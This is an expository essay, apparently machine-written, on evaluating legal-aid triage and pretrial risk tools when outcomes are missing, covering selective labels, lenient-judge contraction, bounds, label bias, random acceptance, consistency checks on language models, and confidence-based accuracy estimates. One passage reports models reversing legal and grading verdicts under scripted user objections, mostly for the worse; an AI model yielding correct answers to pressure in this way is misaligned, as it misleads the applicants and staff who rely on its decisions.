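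Evaluators often have outcome data only for released defendants. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), for example, compares a new statistical model with the VPRAI, an existing pretrial risk tool, on released defendants only, and acknowledges the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the same problem arises wherever institutions screen people in or out, and that evaluators rarely have a representative sample.

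*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that never exist. For example, an interview could still reveal a declined applicant's income, but not whether a lawyer would have saved her home. An evaluator could ask experts to guess that missing outcome, as *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe. That study treats the guesses as imperfect and keeps them separate from the observed outcomes, which seems wise.

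### Learning from lenient judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction. Some judges release more defendants than others, and many courts assign cases more or less at random. A defendant jailed by a strict judge might therefore have gone free under a lenient one, whose records contain outcomes for similar defendants.

Take two invented judges who each hear 1,000 similar cases. Judge A, the most lenient in the court, releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 miss court. Judge B releases 800, of whom 76 miss court. An evaluator wants to know whether a risk-scoring program would choose better than Judge B, and proceeds as follows:

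1. Take the 900 defendants whom Judge A released, since the court has an outcome for every one of them.
2. Rank them with the program, from highest predicted risk to lowest.
3. Remove the 100 with the highest predicted risk, as if the program had jailed them. This leaves 800 releases out of 1,000 cases, the same rate as Judge B's.
4. Count how many of the remaining 800 missed court, and compare that number with Judge B's 76.

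If the count is 50, Judge A's decisions plus the program's extra detentions would have led to 26 fewer missed court dates than Judge B's decisions, with the same number of people in jail. The evaluator can make this comparison without guessing any outcomes.

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences among judges in this way and concluded that algorithmic predictions could improve bail decisions. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The extra defendants jailed by stricter judges seemed to come from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just from the next-riskiest group. Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi later extended the approach to immigration detention, according to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023).

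Contraction requires that the judges receive comparable cases, which random assignment should ensure, and that they affect the outcome only by deciding whom to release. Chen, Li and Mao treat the second condition as automatic, but it could fail if Judge A also orders closer supervision, because the supervision itself may make the people she releases return more often. The method uses only the most lenient judge's caseload, which may be small, and it cannot test a program that would release more people than that judge does.

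The count of 50 reflects Judge A's decisions as well as the program's, because Judge A had already jailed 100 people before the program ranked anybody. If the program had chosen 800 people to release from the full 1,000, it might have included 30 of those 100 in place of 30 others. Nobody knows how the 30 jailed people would have behaved if released. If all of them had missed court, the program's total could have been as high as 80, which is worse than Judge B's. Contraction is therefore most reliable when the program would also jail nearly everyone whom the lenient judge jailed.

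Even a sound comparison does not settle which outcomes matter. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Rambachan, who also studied replacing judges with algorithms, reached a more cautious conclusion. He wrote that full replacement "has ambiguous effects that depend on the policy maker's objective".

#### Estimating the outcomes of the people in jail

It is tempting to go further and use the two judges to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved. Judge A released 100 more people than Judge B and had 14 more missed court dates, so:

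estimated failure rate = (90 − 76) / (900 − 800) = 14%

Economists call judge assignment an instrumental variable here, meaning something that changes who gets released but has no other connection to the outcome. At best, the 14% describes defendants whose release depended on which judge they drew. Even that requires Judge A to release everyone Judge B would have released, a condition called monotonicity.

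Judges can violate monotonicity without any sign of it in their overall rates. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent:

| Judge | Negligent people found liable | Careful people found liable | Everyone found liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| 2 | 70% | 30% | 54% |
| 3 | 55% | 45% | 51% |

Judge 1 looks the harshest but is the least likely to find a careful person liable, because she makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. Reading the last column as a scale of severity would therefore give the wrong idea of what happens when a case moves from one judge to another. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) shows how similar violations can arise when judges of different backgrounds weigh the same case differently. This criticism applies to the subtraction but not to contraction itself,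 which only counts outcomes within one judge's caseload and so does not need the judges to have a consistent order of severity.

Applying the 14% to all 1,000 defendants also requires assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the judge's influence on release is unrelated to the defendant's risk. Chen, Li and Mao, who call contraction a "heuristic", state this assumption formally. It is doubtful, because judges probably disagree most about borderline defendants, who are unlikely to be typical. Chen, Li and Mao consider the assumptions needed for an exact answer too strong, so they derive bounds, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data. In the example, between 90 and 190 of Judge A's 1,000 defendants would have missed court if she had released them all, because anywhere from none to all of her 100 detainees might have done so.

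These methods all need decision-makers who differ in how generous they are. If an office leaves every refusal to one program with fixed rules, no applicant has a chance of drawing a more generous decision-maker, and the comparison is no longer possible. Offices that plan to automate should therefore keep their old records of which intake worker decided which case.

### How far can recall be pinned down?

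The same reasoning gives the bounds on recall for the 10,000 applicants. If M, the number of eligible people declined, is 0, recall is 100%, and if M is 6,000, recall is 3,600 / 9,600, or 37.5%. This kind of worst-case analysis goes back to the economist Charles Manski, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) applies it to the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. The method's advantage is that it requires no assumptions about why some outcomes are missing.

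Modest evidence can narrow the range. The office might have documents proving that 3,000 of the declined applicants were over the income limit. Or it might send another 1,000 applicants, picked at random from the same queue, to a generous intake worker. Suppose she accepts 550, and lawyers find 430 of them eligible. Then at least 43% of these applicants are eligible, and at most 88%, since all 450 she declined might be eligible too. Ignoring chance variation, between 4,300 and 8,800 of the original 10,000 are eligible.

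| Evidence about the declined group | Possible values of M | Possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 6,000 | 37.5% to 100% |
| 60 correct reversals on appeal | 60 to 6,000 | 37.5% to 98.4% |
| Proof that 3,000 were over the income limit | 0 to 3,000 | 54.5% to 100% |
| Results from the generous intake worker | 700 to 5,200 | 40.9% to 83.7% |
| All of the above | 700 to 3,000 | 54.5% to 83.7% |

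The successful appeals barely change the range, although managers may watch them most closely. The generous intake worker's results are far more informative, because they show that the system misses at least 700 eligible people.

An evaluator can get a single number by assuming that accepted and declined applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to be eligible. Accepted applicants then stand in for declined ones, so if the office accepts one in four applicants of some type, each accepted applicant of that type counts as four. Liu and colleagues show that this assumption allows a single answer only if every type of applicant has some chance of acceptance. A program with fixed rules can break that condition by declining everyone of a given type, which leaves nobody to stand in for them.

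*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) suggests using experts' consistent decisions to fill in some of the missing outcomes. If experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, the evaluator assumes that such cases would have turned out badly. This is reasonable when the consistency comes from expertise. But if the experts all misread the eligibility criteria in the same way, their mistake would become a reference label. This could have happened with the eviction rule that both Missouri researchers overlooked.

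### An outcome that measures the wrong thing

Having an outcome for every case does not help if it measures something other than what the office cares about. In the best-known example, from American health care, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that chose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

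The program did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An evaluator comparing the predictions with actual costs would have found little sign of bias.

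Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the same scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, which the researchers link to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. A program that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

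The researchers also trained three new programs, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile when the program predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

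A legal-aid office could repeat this mistake by measuring need by the hours staff had spent on similar clients. Clients who speak little English might have received fewer hours because they found it harder to phone the office. A program trained on those hours would rank people like them lower, and its predictions would look accurate when tested against the same records. More data would not average out the error, because the records consistently understate these clients' need.

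Criminal justice has a similar problem. The PSA predicts arrests, but some people offend without being arrested, and police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues (2024) warn that adding information to such a tool can make it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. A useful check is to compare the system's scores with an outcome its developers did not train it on, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with health.

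### Following up and accepting at random

The most direct remedy is to contact declined applicants and find out whether they were eligible when they applied. A random sample is enough. Suppose the office tries 300 people and reaches 180, of whom 36 were eligible. That is 20%, which would imply 1,200 eligible people among the 6,000 declined and a recall of 75%. But the 120 people it could not reach may differ from the rest, especially if some have lost their homes. Recall would be 83% if none of them was eligible and 54% if all of them were. This is the selective-labels problem again, so extra effort to reach the last 120 may be worth more than a larger sample. Court records can help, because they show what happened to tenants even when the office cannot reach them.

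Follow-up cannot show what a lawyer would have achieved for people who never had one. To learn that, the office has to accept some people it would otherwise decline, choosing them at random. Suppose it randomly picks 100 of 300 borderline tenants and represents them. If 60% of them keep their homes, compared with 40% of the other 200, representation appears to have helped about one in five of those represented. Because the office chose at random, the difference is unlikely to come from picking stronger cases.

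Random acceptance also helps a system that learns from its own results. If a program wrongly rates subtenants as ineligible, it declines them all and collects no evidence of the mistake. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, notes that updating a model only on accepted individuals may give poor results for this reason.

The ethical objection is that a lottery may give a place to someone whose case the office considers weaker than that of a person who goes without. Someone facing eviction next week has also not agreed to take part in an experiment. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Selective Confounding* (2023) lists ethics, cost and a lack of data among the reasons why randomised trials are often impractical.

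The usual argument for filling some places by lottery is that they are already rationed, so some deserving people will go without help however the office chooses. If the office's ranking is unreliable near the cut-off, a lottery among applicants there does little harm to any of them and may reveal mistakes that would otherwise continue for years. This argument is convincing for borderline cases that staff cannot confidently rank. It is much weaker for emergencies, which the office should keep out of any lottery, and for applicants far below the cut-off, who would take places from people with clearly stronger claims.

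Research funders provide a precedent. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a form of randomised selection for grants, which *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) compares with alternatives. The details need care. In one of the paper's examples, a slight change to the estimates for a single proposal turns a firm choice of the top three into a lottery among all ten. An office should therefore fix in advance who enters the draw. (Losing a research grant is also less serious than losing a home, so the precedent supports the mechanism more than the ethics.)

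A randomised comparison of old and new triage is easier to defend, because the office is seriously considering both. It assigns each applicant to one system by lot and has lawyers check the accepted files without knowing which system chose them. Suppose each system handles 5,000 applicants, and the old one accepts 1,800 eligible people while the new one accepts 1,980. Random assignment should give both systems about the same number of eligible applicants, so that unknown number cancels out:

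new recall / old recall = 1,980 / 1,800 = 1.10

The office can calculate that the new system's recall is about 10% higher in relative terms without examining any declined cases. But the comparison doesn't show whether, for example, recall rose from 60% to 66% or from 80% to 88%, so the office still needs follow-up to learn how many people both systems miss. The office should also repeat the calculation for groups such as applicants with limited English, since a system could find more eligible people overall while missing more in one of these groups.

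*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, by Imai and colleagues, reports a related experiment on the PSA in Wisconsin. They randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw the scores, and found that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Random assignment let them separate the effect of the tool from differences between cases. The experiment did not show how any particular jailed defendant would have behaved if released, because the judge still decided whom to release.

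## Can contradictions in a system's own answers expose its errors?

Later outcomes are missing mainly for the people a system turned away, but an evaluator can still give the system a slightly altered version of one of their cases and compare the two answers. If the system declines a tenant and then accepts her after somebody rewords her story, at least one answer is normally wrong, even if nobody knows which. This is a consistency check, which tests whether answers to related cases can all be right together. Because it needs no outcomes, it avoids the problem of selective labels and works on the 6,000 declined applicants as well as the 4,000 accepted ones.

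### Testing software without an answer key

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever testers use to decide if a program has passed a test, such as a hand calculation for a payroll program. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, drew attention to programs that have no practical oracle, a difficulty now known as the oracle problem. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains that language models have made this problem more common. Developers who trained their own models had to collect labelled examples, and could keep some for testing. Those who build on a ready-made model, such as a legal-aid office that writes instructions for a commercial chatbot, usually have none.

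In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they must, so the tester doesn't need to know what any single output should be. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a map. On a large map, it is hard to verify that the shortest distance from C to A is 34. But the distance from A to C must be the same, so the tester swaps the two points and runs the program again. If the second answer is 30, the program has a bug. The tester can also split the route at an intermediate point and check that the shortest distances for the two parts add up to the total.

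Swapping the points is a valid test only if every road runs in both directions. On a map with one-way streets, a correct program could give two different distances. The tester therefore has to know the subject well enough to say which relations always hold, which is often difficult in law.

### Why a contradiction proves an error

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the idea as a general rule. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be related inputs, and let f be the model. The evaluator chooses a relation P between inputs and a relation Q between answers, such that whenever the inputs satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy Q. The model is consistent if its own answers obey the same rule:

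P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Suppose that whenever inputs satisfy a condition P, their true answers satisfy a condition Q. If the inputs satisfy P but the model's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one of those answers is wrong. Nobody has to know the true answers, but they must exist, and P must really guarantee Q. In a rewording check, P means that the two texts say the same thing, and Q means that the two answers are equal.

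Fluri and colleagues designed the method for systems that may outperform any human checker. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. In rare cases, rotating or mirroring the board in a way that made no difference to the game changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A system can therefore be excellent on average and still make severe mistakes that a novice could recognise.

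They also ran two legal experiments, on models that are now old. In the first, a classifier predicted whether the facts of a case showed a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right about 82% of the time. The researchers had GPT-3.5 reword one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only in cases where the classifier had been close to 50–50. But when they reworded the fact to which the classifier gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions. An evaluator who had reworded only random facts would have thought the classifier very stable. (Users of a commercial model usually can't see which fact it weighs most, but they can reword each sentence in turn.)

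In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 decided whether 1,560 suspects should get bail. For each suspect, the researchers wrote ten altered criminal records, five more serious than the original and five less. A worse record should never lead to a more favorable decision, but the model broke this rule for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of the contradictions involved a third answer the model could give, "undecided". The model switched from refusing bail to granting it on a worse record in only three cases, and from granting bail to refusing it on a better record in seven.

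Fluri and colleagues think the rate of contradictions was low because each record had only a few features, which let the model apply simple rules. Applicants for legal aid describe their problems in their own words, so contradictions may be more common in legal triage.

### How stable are models' answers to legal questions?

The simplest consistency check is to ask the same question again, word for word. Because the two inputs are identical, a difference in meaning can't explain a difference in the answers.

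In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) turned 500 American federal appeals in which one judge had dissented into short summaries of the facts and arguments. They asked three models which side should win each case. They asked every question 20 times and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero.

| Model | Questions with contradictory answers | Answers that matched the court's ruling |
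|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also tried OpenAI's o1, which has a fixed temperature of 1, on 50 of the questions. It gave contradictory answers to 14.

Claude 3.5 was far more stable than GPT-4o but matched the court no more often, so a stable model is not necessarily an accurate one. (The judges themselves had split on these cases, so nobody should expect a model to match the court nearly every time.)

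A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found none of the analyses unsound. The models had weighed the same arguments differently from one run to the next. *Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly notes that more than one answer may be viable when a question allows several legal approaches. If Hart was right that existing law gives no answer in some borderline cases, two opposite decisions might both be permissible. A triage system that contradicts itself on such a case still treats people arbitrarily, because two tenants with the same facts could get different decisions, but the evaluator should count this as arbitrariness and not as a proven error.

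All four of those models date from 2024, and later tests differ too much to show a clear trend. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked models to judge questions of ordinary legal meaning as "covered" or "not covered", and phrased each question in nine ways. Every model was inconsistent. On 33 items, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave one answer to five of the phrasings and the opposite answer to the other four. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reworded questions about human-rights cases for five small open models, without changing the facts or the legal authority. Between 13.8% and 23.3% of the answers changed, which is only four to seven of the roughly 30 cases per model.

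*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models acted as graders on non-legal tasks, such as detecting toxic text, and the researchers selected items on which the models were likely to be uncertain. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a question, added a string of random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. These figures are lower than most of the legal ones, possibly because the models were better or the tasks were different.

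The same models were much less stable when somebody disagreed with them. Scripted objections changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and where a correct answer was available, most changes were for the worse. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model when nothing of substance changed, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. Some applicants using an intake chatbot will argue with a refusal and others will accept it, so an evaluator should test whether the two groups get different decisions on the same facts.

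### Four checks for legal intake

Suppose a tenant, Maria Lopez, writes: "I live in San Bernardino with my two children and earn $2,000 a month. In March I complained to my landlord about mould. In April he gave me a notice to leave." An evaluator could change her account in four ways.

| Check | Alteration | What should hold | A possible exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Gave me a notice to leave" becomes "told me in writing to move out" | Same decision | The office's rules give "notice" a specific legal meaning |
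| Reordering facts | Her income moves to the end | Same decision | The new order obscures which event came first |
| Irrelevant name | "Maria Lopez" becomes "Emma Clark" | Same decision | The office already acts against someone called Emma Clark |
| Imminent hearing | She adds, "My hearing is on Friday" | Urgency does not fall | The hearing is about an unrelated matter |

For the first three checks, Q requires the two decisions to be equal. The hearing check is one-sided, because the new fact may raise her priority or leave it unchanged:

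urgency(with hearing) ≥ urgency(without hearing)

The rule covers urgency and not acceptance because an office that needs a week to prepare might properly refer a Friday case to somebody who can act sooner. If the rule required the office to accept the same person both times, it would count that referral as a contradiction.

Rewording needs the most care. *Jagged Judges* avoided paraphrases in its stability tests because they can subtly change the meaning, especially when a decision depends on the exact words of a policy. In Maria's case, "told me in writing" might describe a formal notice or an angry text message. Reordering can also change the meaning. Maria's complaint came before the notice, which might suggest that her landlord was retaliating, so the reordered version has to keep the dates.

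### Facts that defeat a claim

Legal conclusions are often what lawyers and philosophers call defeasible, meaning that new facts can overturn them without showing that the original reasoning was wrong. In mathematics, by contrast, a valid conclusion stays valid when somebody adds another premise. Maria may qualify for help on the facts she gave, but if she adds that her landlord is a client of the same office, the lawyers will probably have to turn her away because of the conflict of interest.

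In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) separate changes that should affect the result of a criminal case from changes that should not. A defendant's wealth or the order of the description should not affect which laws apply, but self-defence, intent or the amount of money involved may change the result completely.

Even the plausible rule that a tenant in worse trouble should never be less likely to get help can have exceptions. If Maria adds that she owes six months' rent, she is in more trouble but may also have a weaker defence, so an office that gives priority to winnable cases could reasonably decline her. Fluri and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when testing a model on bail decisions. They asked it whether to release each suspect rather than whether the suspect would reoffend, partly because an extra crime might, in some unlikely cases, go with a lower risk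 of reoffending.

A lawyer should therefore read at least the altered cases that produce contradictions. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports about 560,000 tests on three older models, none of them on legal tasks. The researchers checked 967 apparent contradictions by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was an alteration that changed the text too much or too little. For example, an automatic misspelling changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

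Evaluators can also change the input in a way that should alter the answer and see whether it does. Chen, Cai and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 on one such measure. The measure counts any change of answer, so a model that switched answers at random could score well. The researchers also checked whether the new answer cited the right laws, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 on that check. But someone has to work out which laws are right, and consistency checks are supposed to avoid that kind of labelling.

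### How many errors do contradictions prove?

Suppose an evaluator tests m pairs of cases and finds v inconsistent pairs. No answer belongs to more than one pair. Each inconsistent pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least v of the 2m answers are wrong:

error rate ≥ v / (2m)

If an evaluator rewords 500 applicants' accounts and the decision changes for 60 of them, at least 60 of the 1,000 answers (6%) are wrong.

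When the two accept-or-decline decisions in a pair should be the same, the evaluator can also calculate the maximum number of errors. An inconsistent pair contains exactly one wrong answer, while a consistent pair contains either none or two. If both answers were wrong in all 440 consistent pairs, the system made 60 + 880 = 940 errors. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

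Even the 6% minimum holds only if every contradiction is genuine. If a lawyer confirmed only 62% of them, the proportion Cho and colleagues found, about 37 would remain and the minimum would fall to 3.7%. The count should also exclude contradictions on questions where both answers are reasonable.

The minimum of 60 errors also covers the original and reworded accounts together, so the system might have decided all 500 original cases correctly and made every error on the rewordings. In the tests by Cho and colleagues, the original answer was right in about half of the contradictions. If the rewordings are as natural as the originals, the evaluator can reasonably expect the errors to split about evenly between them. That would mean 30 errors in the 500 real applicants' cases, again 6%.

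The formula doesn't apply when pairs share an answer. If an evaluator compares one original case with ten variants, a single wrong answer to the original could produce ten contradictions. A safe minimum for the number of errors is the fewest answers that would have to change to remove every contradiction. For example, if a model favours one party in 14 of 20 identical runs and the other party in 6, at least 6 of the answers are wrong, provided the question has only one right answer.

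In the bail experiment, GPT-3.5 gave 11 answers for each of 1,560 suspects, or 17,160 in total. The researchers found contradictions for 78 suspects, or 5%. These prove that at least 78 answers, about 0.5% of the total, were wrong, counting "undecided" as an answer. The 5% figure is not an estimate of the model's error rate.

### Errors that cause no contradiction

A system that makes the same mistake every time will pass a consistency check. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, the original answer was wrong but the check found no problem in about 27% of tests, and the answer was wrong and the check flagged it in another 10%. The checks therefore caught only about 10 of every 37 wrong answers. Cho and colleagues explain that a model that gets the original wrong often gets the altered version wrong in a similar way. For example, a triage system that wrongly treats all subtenants as ineligible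 would decline them however they worded their accounts.

A system that declines everyone is perfectly consistent, like the imaginary program that refuses every Colombian asylum applicant. If it also gives everyone the lowest urgency, it passes all four intake checks, since a hearing on Friday can't lower the urgency any further. Its proven minimum error rate would be zero, yet in the running example it would have turned away at least the 3,600 people whom lawyers found eligible.

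An evaluator could expose this system's error by raising a clearly qualified tenant's income above the limit and checking that the decision changes. But the evaluator must already know that the tenant qualifies at her original income to know that the decision should change. A useful set of checks therefore needs at least a few cases with reliable answers, including some that the system should accept.

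Making a system more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. A developer could remove all contradictions between answers to identical questions by storing the first answer and returning it each time, but this would not correct any mistakes. Fluri and colleagues also found that improving one kind of consistency might not improve another. When they instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each forecasting question before answering, the rate of large contradictions between questions and their opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the rate between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

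Contradictions are probably most useful for choosing which cases people should read, as Cho and colleagues suggest. The hypothetical service could run its 6,000 declined applications through the system again in several wordings and send an intake worker every case that the system accepts at least once. If that happened in 5% of cases, staff would have 300 to review. At the usual length of an intake interview, this would take 100 to 150 hours, instead of the thousands of hours needed to review all 6,000. Several reruns are worthwhile because a contradiction may not appear every time. When Cho and colleagues repeated their failed tests nine more times, only 28% failed on every run.

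The intake worker might well find eligible people among the 300, and the office could help them. But the 300 are the cases on which the system gives inconsistent answers, so their eligibility rate is a poor guide to the rate among the other 5,700. Any subtenants whom the system consistently declines would still be among the 5,700.

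## Can confidence scores or agreement between models replace correct answers?

A system that always declines subtenants passes every consistency check, so evaluators have looked for other signals that need no new labels. One is the confidence score that many systems attach to each answer. An office can also watch for changes in the applications it receives, or run several programs on the same cases and see how often they agree. Under the right assumptions, evaluators can use confidence and agreement to estimate accuracy numerically, but they cannot confirm those assumptions from unlabelled cases.

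### Adding up confidence scores

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. It usually calculates a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and the highest score is its confidence in its answer. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify 80% of the cases it answers with 80% confidence.

Calibrated scores would show how many eligible people a system turns away, and nobody would have to open the declined files. Suppose the hypothetical service's program declined 4,000 applicants with 95% confidence and the other 2,000 with 80% confidence. If the scores are calibrated, it wrongly declined 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 200 + 400 = 600 eligible people. The elusion rate would be 10% and recall 86%.

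The scores must be calibrated for declined applicants in particular. A program that is overconfident when it declines people and underconfident when it accepts them can still be calibrated across all 10,000 cases. Developers can adjust the scores to fit labelled cases, but an office's labels come mostly from people it accepted, so the selective-labels problem applies here too.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tested average confidence on classifiers whose new data differed from the data they had learned from. They note that a classifier calibrated on old data is seldom calibrated on new data. Their alternative, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), does not need a score of 0.8 to mean 80%. In legal triage it would work like this:

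1. Take 1,000 past cases with reliable labels. Suppose the program got 900 of them right.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 900 of those cases exceed, say 0.72.
3. Run the program on 1,000 new cases and count how many exceed 0.72. If 820 do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The next table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in four of their tests, after they recalibrated the classifiers on the old data.

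| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 points | 1.6 points |
| ImageNet pictures from new sources | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| New subtypes of living things | 26.1 points | 11.4 points |
| New subtypes of objects | 29.9 points | 18.3 points |

ATC did better than average confidence in every test, and on the first two datasets it was accurate enough to be useful. In the last two tests, the categories were the same as in training, but the pictures showed subtypes that were missing from the training data. A housing program would have a similar problem if it were trained on applications from people who rent flats and then received applications from people who own mobile homes. An error of 18 points could make a 70% accurate program look 88% accurate.

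Confidence scores are also least useful for the most dangerous errors. Gorbett and Jana (2026) point out in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* that a model's own uncertainty does not reveal an error when the model is certain of its answer. They had a second model read the first model's answer, and this detected errors better than the first model's uncertainty did on general-knowledge and mathematics questions.

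### Changed cases and increased errors

Input drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives. An office can detect it by comparing this month's applications with last year's, for example by checking what share mention court papers or are in Spanish.

Drift and a rise in errors can each happen without the other. If a radio advert brings in hundreds of tenants from a neighbouring town, with the same problems as everyone else, the mix of applicants changes, but the program may handle them just as well. If a funder lowers the income limit and nobody updates the program, it starts making mistakes immediately, even though the applications look the same as before. The confidence scores don't change either, because the program is still applying the old limit.

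Even when the inputs clearly change, they may not show whether errors have become more common. Suppose a program accepts every tenant who has received court papers and declines everybody else. Last year, the office labelled 1,000 cases:

| | Eligible | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Court papers | 450 | 50 |
| No court papers | 150 | 350 |

The program was right in 450 + 350 = 800 cases, or 80%. This month, 700 of 1,000 applicants have court papers, up from 500, and nobody has labelled the new cases.

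The court may have started enclosing the office's leaflet with its papers, so more people with papers apply. In that case, 90% of applicants with papers would still be eligible, as would 30% of those without. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The program would now be right in 630 + 210 = 840 cases, or 84%.

Another possibility is that layoffs have pushed more applicants under the income limit. As before, 75% of eligible applicants and 12.5% of ineligible applicants have court papers, but more applicants are eligible, a change called label shift. For 700 of the 1,000 applicants to have papers, 920 must be eligible, because 0.75 × 920 + 0.125 × 80 = 700. The program would wrongly decline 230 people and wrongly accept 10, so its accuracy would be 76%.

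The applications are identical in both cases, yet the program wrongly declines 90 people in the first and 230 in the second. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without restrictions on the classifier, an evaluator can work out its accuracy on new unlabelled cases only by assuming enough to determine how likely each answer is to be correct for each kind of new case. No single method can be right under both covariate shift and label shift, and they acknowledge that ATC must also fail in some situations.

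More recent methods still need such assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives old labelled cases more weight when they resemble the new ones. In the example, each old case with court papers would count as 1.4 cases and each one without them as 0.6. The estimate would be 84% whether the cause was the leaflet or the layoffs. The paper notes that methods for estimating performance commonly assume that only the inputs have changed. It tries to handle both changes in population and faults in the data. A legal-aid office could easily face both at once if new applicants arrived just as a redesigned form began to lose their income details.

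*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with POT, a method that uses the mix of correct answers in the training data as a fixed reference. As the mix of the detector's answers shifted, POT's estimates stayed steadier than those from average confidence, and most were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate. A fixed reference would be riskier in legal aid, because layoffs could change the true share of eligible applicants and make last year's mix outdated.

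### Calculating accuracy from agreement

An evaluator can sometimes calculate the accuracy of each of three classifiers without any labels. For example, this can work when all three decide whether to accept or decline the same applicants, half of whom are eligible. Each classifier must be as accurate on eligible people as on ineligible people, and the classifiers must make their mistakes independently.

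Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for their accuracies, and a₁₂ for the share of cases on which the first two agree. The earlier formula for agreement between a system and its labels applies here too:

a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives a simpler form:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The same equation holds for the other two pairs. The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

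Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last leaves only p₁:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and the first classifier is 90% accurate. Substituting this into the other equations gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 30%, so the evaluator has to assume the classifiers do better than guessing. Two classifiers would not be enough because they give only one equation for two unknowns.

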